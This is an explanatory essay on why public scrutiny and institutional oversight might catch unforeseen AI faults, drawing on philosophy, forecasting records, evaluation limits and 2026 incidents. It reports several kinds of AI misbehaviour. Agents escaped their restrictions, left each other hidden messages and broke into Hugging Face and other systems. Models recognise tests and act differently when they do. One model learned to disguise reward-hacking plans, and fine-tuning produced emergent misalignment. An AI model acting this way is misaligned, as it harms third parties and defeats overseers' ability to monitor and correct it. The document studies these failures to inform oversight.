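# Public scrutiny and institutional oversight as responses to unpredictable AI risks

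## What is the case for developing AI under public scrutiny?

Public scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of AI developers by people they do not control, such as scientists, journalists and citizens. Institutional oversight is examination by those with a formal right to demand information or change, such as regulators, courts, legislatures, company boards and evaluators under contract. Various philosophers, AI researchers and writers recommend both as ways to cope with the unpredictability of AI models. Developers train a modern AI model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output fits the examples and goals they supply. Because nobody writes out beforehand everything the finished model will do, developers don't start with a complete list of its abilities and faults, and neither does anyone else.

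The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train some of the most capable AI models. An unforeseen risk is a fault or ability that the developer did not predict specifically enough to guard against. For example, a company that warns in general terms about deceptive models has still failed to foresee the particular deception that turns up in its product. When prediction fails, advocates of scrutiny hope to rely on error correction, which means finding a mistake after someone has made it and repairing it before it does lasting damage.

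### The argument in five premises

1. Some serious faults will be unforeseen. This is a modest claim. AI need not be wholly unpredictable for it to be true; it is enough that a developer's tests leave gaps and that some of the gaps hide serious harm. But the faults must also show themselves somehow before the damage is permanent, or nobody inside or outside the company will find them in time.

2. A small group with an interest in the outcome overlooks or excuses its own errors. Ordinary fallibility is not enough here, since outsiders are fallible too. The insiders' errors have to lean in one direction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, suggests why they might: builders get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do and much less about whether it is safe, so optimism has freer rein on the question of safety. He puts this forward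 as a plausible speculation.

3. More critics, and more varied ones, find more of the errors. This depends on the critics being independent of one another. Suppose each critic has a 5 percent chance of noticing a given fault. Fifty critics who search independently will all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Fifty critics who share the same methods and the same assumptions may do hardly better than one. Somebody also has to separate the real findings from the false alarms, and that job grows with the number of critics.

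4. Critics need information and protection. For disclosure to be worthwhile, there must be information that suffices to find a fault without sufficing to exploit it. Protection means that a critic can speak without losing a job, a lawsuit or access to the model.

5. Findings matter only if someone can compel a response. That takes a body with legal or contractual power over the developer, enough competence to understand the finding, and enough independence and speed to act on it.

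The conclusion is that developers should work where outsiders can see their mistakes and institutions can intervene. This conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if a university team proves that a model is dangerous but nobody has the power to withdraw it, the proof doesn't protect anyone. Even if the argument is sound, it establishes only that public scrutiny has a benefit, which must be weighed against the help that disclosure gives to attackers and rivals.

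### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the case for developing AI under public scrutiny comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which discusses opinions on religion, morals and politics. Mill argued that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. He considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, so they may suppress harmful opinions on fallible judgment too. He answered that presuming a belief true because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent such attempts. Even our best beliefs, he wrote, rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

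Mill's reasoning about opinions carries over fairly well to a developer's claim that its model is safe. The claim deserves more trust if people who wanted to break the model had the means to try and failed. Mill also thought that people can't correct their mistakes through experience alone, because they usually have to argue over what an event means. He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and thought it benefits the disinterested bystander instead. In a dispute about AI, that bystander is more likely to be a judge, a legislator or an unaffiliated researcher than anyone at the company or among its fiercest opponents.

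However, Mill defended a right to speak, not a right to information, so a developer's critics can be free to speak without having access to its test results. He also accepted some legal limits on speech. In a note on tyrannicide, he allowed the state to punish instigation to a specific act if an overt act followed and was probably connected to the instigation. Appealing to Mill alone therefore can't settle what to do about publications that help attackers.

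Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, extended the idea from opinions to policies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes what societies do and nobody can know today what people will discover only later. He added that social life is too complex for anyone to foresee the full effect of a change, and that the surprises grow with the size of the change. He therefore favored piecemeal reform, in which reformers alter one institution, watch what happens, and adjust, keeping the steps small enough to tell which cause had which effect. Rulers who suppress criticism lose this feedback.

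According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper denied that the majority is always right and valued democracy chiefly because it removes bad rulers without bloodshed. He asked how to arrange institutions so that incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. On that view, oversight of AI could work even if most citizens never learn how a model functions, as long as somebody can stop a developer in the middle of a serious mistake. But Popper was also wary of very large changes, which makes his views hard to reconcile with building AI quickly, even in the open. A general-purpose model that enters schools, offices and armies in the same year is such a change, however much its developer publishes about it.

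The terms "anticipation" and "resilience" come from *Trial Without Error*, a letter by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), dated a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Anticipation tries to prevent evils before they occur, while resilience is the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties afterwards. Wildavsky argued that people who must know how a thing will turn out before they try it can never do anything new. In his view, the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have, so guarding against all of them uses up the resources a society needs for recovery. It also favours large organisations whose uniform response to a surprise is likely to be "as wrong as it is late".

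Wildavsky did not want to rely on resilience for everything, because that would overload it. He would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealt with the rest as they came. He kept this exception in his later book, *Searching for Safety*, where he held that resilience is usually better but that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. We cannot determine from an analysis of reactors whether advanced AI belongs under the rule or the exception. Advocates of scrutiny tend to overlook another point in his letter. He wanted variety, so that no single failure would bring down everything, and he said he would limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. Someone who accepts this reasoning should worry about an economy that depends on two or three AI models, even if their makers publish every test.

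David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, argues for combining openness with rivalry. *David Brin's transparency page*, a guide to his essays, recommends openness as a general policy for an era of unexpected dangers, because a society detects more errors when many people watch, and watch the watchers. *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes the underlying argument that all minds, including those of leaders, delude themselves, and that no discipline a mind applies to itself fully cures this. Logic and self-doubt may cut the error rate by half, or even by a factor of a hundred, but a mind will still miss some of its own delusions. The essay's remedy is reciprocal accountability, in which rivals criticise one another inside arenas with rules, such as markets, courts, science and democracy.

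Brin applies this principle to AI in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul*. He argues that people will soon be too slow to follow what AI systems do, so the systems should police each other. Each would have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware and would earn rewards, such as memory or processing power, for exposing another's misconduct. This approach is attractive for unforeseen risks because nobody would need to define misconduct in advance. He thinks regulation moves too slowly to be enough on its own. Brin (2026) still describes rivalry as the only method that ever tamed human predators.

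All this is based on the history of human institutions, and the behavior of rival lawyers is weak evidence of how rival software would behave. Bostrom argued in 2017 that AI systems built from one template may all contain the same flaw, and that having many systems does not guarantee that any of them will serve human interests. Brin writes in the WIRED essay that he does not know whether his scheme will work. The argument for scrutiny by people does not depend on that scheme, only on his simpler observation that criticism has to come from someone its target cannot silence.

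### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied these ideas to AI companies in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one by the end of the decade.

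His reasoning starts with a guess that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. He thinks automation will make the secret easier to keep, since the project will need fewer people. Meanwhile, the company would use the unreleased model in its own research and operations, and to build still stronger systems. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly tiny group of company executives and executive-branch officials would read their reports and choose which concerns to dismiss.

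The hard questions would include whether the model should always obey its official instructions or refuse if the people giving them become corrupt, and whether it is well behaved or only pretending. Another would be whether the company should pay for a redesign that would let engineers monitor the model's reasoning, if the new model would be less powerful and the method might not work. Kokotajlo recalls the physicists who worried, before the first atomic test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He expects arguments with similar stakes but "fewer calculations and more speculation". Outside experts could help, but he expects the White House to admit few because any of them might leak. He also expects the company to tell the president early, because a president who shares the secret will see a whistle-blower as a traitor.

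The size of the group matters because, according to the AI Futures Project essay, some failures of alignment (the match between a system's goals and those its makers intended) lead the system to prevent people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, a single failure that it conceals could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few. He thinks secrecy will most likely lead to a misaligned superhuman system that a handful of people believe is aligned. If the system is in fact aligned, those few people will hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

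Kokotajlo once opposed openness for fear of a race between developers, and he has changed his mind. He now proposes a compromise. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the decisions. Scientists could study the latest models and attack the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. The weights would stay out of the hands of terrorists. To this end he wants:

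- chief executives to promise publicly that they will not train AGI in secret;
- companies to post their best internal results once a model passes agreed scores;
- at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to every model in internal use;
- companies to publish an up-to-date safety case, take public comment on it, and let employees criticise it without prior vetting.

The AI Futures Project essay acknowledges that public scrutiny would let hostile actors learn some things sooner. Its author thinks project leaders will exaggerate this risk, because foreign governments will find out by spying anyway. The Manhattan Project, for example, was kept secret from Congress, but Stalin learned of it through spies. The essay argues that scrutiny would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the safety arguments, though that figure is a guess. Its author says he is not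 confident in the analysis and is even less confident in the policies. The plan would use regulation to force disclosure, but it would not force a company to change course after critics found a problem. He partly concedes this gap when he says that the same tiny group would keep making the decisions.

### Publication, press and institutions

Closing that gap takes more than one method. One is open publication, which makes research, test results and safety reasoning available to anyone. In AI, its most common form is the system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and safeguards. Publication reaches the most critics with the least effort, but the developer usually decides what to include. It can also release information hazards, which are true information whose spread can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a report might include a working recipe for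 a weapon as proof that a model can write one.

Reporters can uncover information that AI companies would rather not publish. They rely heavily on insiders, and laws and contracts govern what insiders may say, so press scrutiny is only as strong as the protection those insiders have. A newspaper can embarrass a developer into acting, but it has no right to inspect the developer's servers or power to order a model off the market.

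Where law or contract provides for it, institutions can require incident reports, which describe dangerous events or near misses to an authority or the public. They can also bring in an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or safety practices. In an embedded assessment, the evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, so they can see much that no system card contains. But an evaluator that a company has invited in and can dismiss has a reason to soften its criticism, and a regulator may be slow or may come to share the outlook of the industry it oversees.

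### Openness about what?

Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and he reaches different conclusions about them. People often argue for or against openness as if it were a single yes-or-no choice.

| What the developer opens | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Mostly beneficial in the near term; near the arrival of very advanced AI, likely to tighten competition and take away a leader's room to pause |
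| Data | No separate verdict; once everyone has the code, data and computing power are what still separate competitors |
| Safety techniques | Good, if little else spills out with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: better public oversight and preparation, but a possible spur to racing |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome, because it builds trust and favours projects whose aims many people share |

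Scrutiny depends on the dimensions of openness that score best, so Bostrom favours a partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. He does not settle who should receive disclosures about capabilities. Technocrats may fear that wide public engagement produces more controversy than understanding, as they think happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Believers in direct democracy answer that programmers, executives and officials should not decide such matters by themselves.

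His list has no separate entry for trained weights. Releasing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, lets anyone run and alter the model. The closest entry on the list is source code. A good argument for publishing findings does not by itself justify publishing weights, because a safety case lets readers criticise the model, whereas the weights let people use it and strip out its safeguards.

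### Four positions

The most open position is to release everything, including the weights, mainly for a political reason. In a 2015 remark that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group holds a monopoly on its power. This approach relies on rivalry to contain misuse, and developers cannot take back a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

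The AI Futures Project essay proposes a compromise in which the public can scrutinize a model without its weights being released. The developer shares findings, capabilities and safety reasoning with the public and gives researchers supervised access, but keeps the model. The case for this compromise depends on the five premises above.

Restricted development keeps the weights and most of the findings inside a small, secure project. This denies attackers useful knowledge, and a project well ahead of its rivals can pause to work on safety or accept a slower, safer system. The drawback, which Kokotajlo warns about, is that very few people check the work.

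The last position is that development should halt because some errors may be impossible to correct. In an April 2023 interview with Jacobs, an engineering company, Brin dismissed the moratorium that many prominent technologists were then requesting. He knew of only one that had worked, the Asilomar moratorium on recombinant genetic engineering. He said it succeeded because the field was compact, its researchers and their governments agreed, and practical solutions were already available, and he saw none of those conditions in AI. Supporters of a halt can reply that conditions change. But a halt would also need considerable oversight, since someone would have to check that no developer was continuing in secret.

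## How much of what AI does can be foreseen?

The argument for public scrutiny starts from the premise that people will fail to foresee some serious faults. Those who argue about this premise often misunderstand each other because they have different kinds of ignorance in mind.

People can fail to foresee what AI does in three ways. They may get the timing wrong, as when engineers are sure that models will someday solve research-level mathematics but misjudge the date by years. They may know the general type of fault but not the form it will take. For example, a developer may know that models tend to exploit loopholes in their instructions without knowing which loophole the next model will exploit, or what damage will follow. Finally, there may be types of fault that nobody has thought of at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call such risks "unknown unknowns" in *International AI Safety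 Report 2026*, a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international bodies.

Not knowing when an ability will arrive gives the argument little support by itself. If everyone agrees that the ability is coming, a developer can build the defences early and wait, although legislatures have more trouble because they need years to pass a law. Not knowing what form a problem will take is enough for the argument, because an engineer who is warned that "the model may cheat" still doesn't know which permission to remove. Not knowing what kinds of problem are possible would make the argument stronger still, because no checklist would be adequate and critics with unusual ideas would be more useful than critics who are merely thorough. But nobody can measure this sort of ignorance in advance, so the evidence for it has to come from past surprises.

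### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Developers can predict one fact about a new model rather well, which is its average training error. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. The error is large when the word that actually comes next had a low probability. Averaged over billions of words, the error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A common version of the formula is:

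L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ

Here C is the computing power, L₀ is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, for example, doubling the computing power cuts the removable error by about 3 percent. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve to their errors, and use it to estimate the error of a much larger model.

The curve contains little information about particular skills. Suppose that one word in a million of the training text is the answer to a long sum. A model could go from failing at long sums to mastering them, and the average would barely move. The average is smooth partly because it combines a vast number of skills that improve at different times. Bengio and colleagues also point out that predicting the next word only partly matches what developers want, which is a helpful and accurate product.

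Many tasks succeed only if every step is right. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate goes from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent. Someone who records only completed tasks will see almost no successes for a long time and then a sudden increase.

Researchers have argued about such leaps since 2022. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted predictable average performance with specific abilities that appeared abruptly, such as three-digit addition. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many more examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are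 Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leaps mostly come from how researchers score the models, as in the ten-step example. Many of the leaps become gradual improvements when the measure gives partial credit.

This was a good reply, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because the forecaster has to know beforehand which ability to track and which finer measure will reveal its gradual progress. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. A ten-step cyberattack may do a great deal of harm if every step succeeds, but it does little if it fails at the ninth.

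In 2025, Song, Xue and colleagues wrote in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, that people often discover unexpected abilities, limitations and tendencies after a system is in use. They cite a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users wrote their requests in an unusual code, which researchers noticed only after its release. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They wrote that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and do not know whether better methods will make them easier to forecast. In one of their examples, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. That leap came from a new way of using the models, so it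 could have happened at any time after release, and a customer could have found it as easily as the developer.

### The record of forecasts

The best evidence about timing comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and scores them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Among other things, they estimated how AI would score on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

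| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster, for example, expected such machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

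The mistake recurred in a later survey. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. The result should be read with some caution, according to a note below the article, because the hard set had only 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three of them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two that no model had solved before.

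Another forecast became outdated even faster. Experts in a study that Bengio and colleagues cite gave even odds that AI would solve 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier.

Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy considerably, but still not above the program's. However, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which makes simple rules look better than they are.

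Trends in AI can change. Bengio and colleagues reported that models succeeded about 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and that the length of task they could complete this reliably had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about five hours in two years. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time for the same measure at 4.2 months, which would bring it to about 26 hours over the same period. If the faster rate held, a government that planned its defences around the slower one would have them ready much too late.

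These results concern abilities that someone had already thought to ask about, and no forecaster had to predict what new faults a model would have. In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term catastrophe, so we cannot use accuracy on benchmarks to settle disputes over the gravest risks.

### A fault its discoverers did not expect

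*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes an experiment that better illustrates how hard it is to foresee what form a risk will take. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of about 6,000 examples, all of them about code. In each example, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them.

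The researchers then asked the altered model questions about other matters. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers contained claims that AI should enslave humans, and others contained malicious advice. The researchers called the result surprising in the paper's abstract.

The control experiments make the effect more puzzling. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, recounts that the effect did not arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the code's apparent purpose also mattered. The effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model.

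The researchers chose both the training examples and the questions, and few companies would deliberately train an assistant to write insecure code, so the 20 percent figure should not be read as a rate for ordinary use. The experiment does show that a fault can appear in behavior that seems unrelated to its cause. Researchers already knew that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so this general kind of fault was familiar. But a careful engineer who noticed the insecure code would probably have worried about insecure programs, not about the model's views on enslaving people.

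Betley's team, working outside OpenAI, found an unforeseen fault by training GPT-4o further through a service the company offers to customers. To find it, they needed to be able to train the model, not just chat with it.

### Why tests before release predict imperfectly

Developers who can't work out a model's faults from theory can try to find them by testing. Companies and governments rely on such tests for decisions about release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it behaves in the world.

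Some of the gap exists because results from one setting don't carry over to another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific test settings. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the change.

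World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes risks that arise from tools, workplace procedures and social networks as well as from a model's individual outputs. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood. A developer that tests a model by itself has not tested how it works within a larger system, such as a bank's payment system.

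Benchmarks often exaggerate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than the test questions. They can also understate how dangerous it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour.

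Rare failures are difficult to rule out through testing. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of passing 300 independent safety trials without a failure. Passing all 300 therefore suggests a failure rate below roughly 1 percent, which could still mean thousands of failures a day if the model is used a million times a day. Even that conclusion holds only if the trials resemble real use, and for new uses nobody knows whether they do.

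Models can also sometimes recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that models may behave differently when they detect one. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. This should concern advocates of scrutiny as much as developers, because fifty outside testers do not provide independent checks if the model can detect that all their scenarios are artificial. Records of what models did in ordinary use may be more useful for finding this problem than another round of testing.

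Once several models score near the maximum on a test suite, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the developer has to write harder questions just as the models become more capable. Some models have also been trained on the answers, which raises their scores without improving their abilities.

Mature industries set a much higher standard than AI developers do. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Such a threshold does not specify how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect.

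Developers can still learn a lot from testing, even though a pass does not guarantee that a model is safe. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has on the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

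### Is the problem ignorance or neglect?

Critics of the premise can accept all of this and still argue that ignorance is not the main problem, since most AI failures belong to classes that researchers named years ago. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Song and colleagues list reward hacking, unwanted power-seeking and sabotage among the known results of giving a system a badly specified goal. California similarly claims that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was foreseeable.

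On this view, the existing warnings were enough, and companies needed to take them seriously and spend time and money on precautions. Many precautions don't require a detailed prediction. An engineer can restrict a model's permissions, keep a record of its actions and prepare to shut it down without knowing which fault will appear.

There is considerable evidence of neglect. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while many of the harms fall on other people. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often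 needs at least 20, so one can tell that four days is short without foreseeing a new kind of fault.

It is easier to name a type of fault than to predict specific cases of it. The warning that "the system will find a loophole" covers both a chess program that exploits a bug and an agent that breaks into another company's computers. After an accident, someone can nearly always find an old paper that describes something similar. A fairer test of foresight is whether a developer who read the warning beforehand would have known what to change.

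Song and colleagues describe a system that cheated on programming tasks and wrote out its plan to do so in its reasoning. This was reward hacking, which anyone could have predicted from researchers' warnings in the literature of 2016. The developer then trained the system to avoid such plans, but it learned to disguise them. It was much harder to predict that this obvious fix would make the cheating less visible.

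Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of AI risk management by cause, which helps in assigning blame. In some cases, experts agree on what to do but organisations fail to do it. For example, safety plans focus on a model's abilities and neglect the risks from how a company deploys it. Other problems lack a scientific consensus, such as how to keep tests valid as models improve. The researchers put the search for unprecedented events in a third group, where traditional methods don't fit the problem. Incident databases help only a little with that search, since they depend on voluntary reports and tend to contain events that attracted attention. Lists of risks can also help, but they may look complete when they are not.

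The critics therefore seem right that the kinds of fault can be foreseen, but wrong that their specific forms can be. The case for scrutiny can rest on the modest finding that developers often know a kind of fault is possible but miss the particular instance. It shouldn't rest on the idea that people can't anticipate what AI will do, since few of the surprises described here were of a wholly new kind. This doesn't refute the first premise, but neglect probably explains a large share of the danger too.

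The kind of scrutiny that helps depends on whether a company failed to foresee a problem or foresaw it and neglected it. If the company did not foresee the problem, the most valuable critics are numerous, varied and well supplied with access, because somebody has to think of what the company missed. A company that neglected the problem may already have the warning in its files. Many more researchers will then add little, and the most useful people are employees who can report the warning safely and officials who can compel the company to act on it. In such cases, it matters more to publish what the company knew, when it knew it and what it did next than to publish the discovery of the fault.

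The neglect of known faults also strengthens the case for prevention, which even Wildavsky accepted for the most likely or most dangerous evils. A developer can guard in advance against a known fault such as reward hacking, though not against one that nobody has imagined. Before a model's release, an authority could reasonably ask for a list of the known classes of fault and the precaution taken against each. It could spot a missing precaution without understanding how the model works.

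## How did the AI failures of 2026 become known?

In 2026, AI agents at several frontier developers entered outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Victims disclosed some of these incidents, newspapers or governments disclosed others, and developers voluntarily disclosed a few. The incidents are a rough test of who notices an unforeseen failure and how long it takes to become public.

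Before an AI failure becomes known, somebody has to notice it, and then somebody has to tell the victim or the public. Better monitoring shortens only the time it takes to notice the failure.

### The delays

In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI's agents entered a portal for Australian Medicare statistics in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. The dates of other developers' cases are less precise. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Meta had a case in August. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

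A weaker lead comes from *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took control of a German website in the spring and used it as a message board.

The table lists the cases with at least a rough date for both the incident and its disclosure. Delays are counted from the first day of the incident.

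| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up unauthorised message boards during training | From 12 May | OpenAI, 5 August | 85 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 98 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days (10 until OpenAI named itself) |
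| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Spring | Reuters, early September | 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Incident in a Google test | May | Wall Street Journal, then Google, by September | About 4 months |

Most of the failures took around three months or longer to become public. In the one case that became public within a week, the victim itself caught the intruder.

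### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the break-in ended. The company had detected the intruder with monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise. By the time it published, it had fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and told the police. It had also used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The agents ran on an open-weight model because the safeguards on the commercial models the company tried first had blocked the attack data.

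Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. It suggested that the agent used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model without safeguards. The attack in fact came from a developer's own test. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, drew on Hugging Face's account and couldn't name the culprit either. Victims usually can't tell where an attack began because they can see only what happened on their own servers.

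### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, one of its monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July about odd activity on its research systems, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them, though it had already replaced two during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

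OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the break-in on 21 July. It had found the problem through its own alarm and acted quickly once it saw the connection. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove most of the attack. But the alarm came six days after the break-in had ended, and it went off because the agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure.

There had been earlier signs:

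- In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around 26 May.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and tightened the rules for its use.
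- On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

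This was partly ignorance and partly neglect. By 6 July, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents could escape their restrictions and share what they learned. That was reason enough to keep the evaluation switched off, although nobody there may have imagined hundreds of agents attacking another company. These facts support California's claim in its lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable. They are also a reason not to rely on publication alone, because no outsider could have seen any of these signs at the time. An employee with a safe way to complain, or an inspector with access to the alerts, might have made a difference in June.

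OpenAI's first public account was useful but incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as a pre-release model. A week later, it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The technical report still refers to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1".

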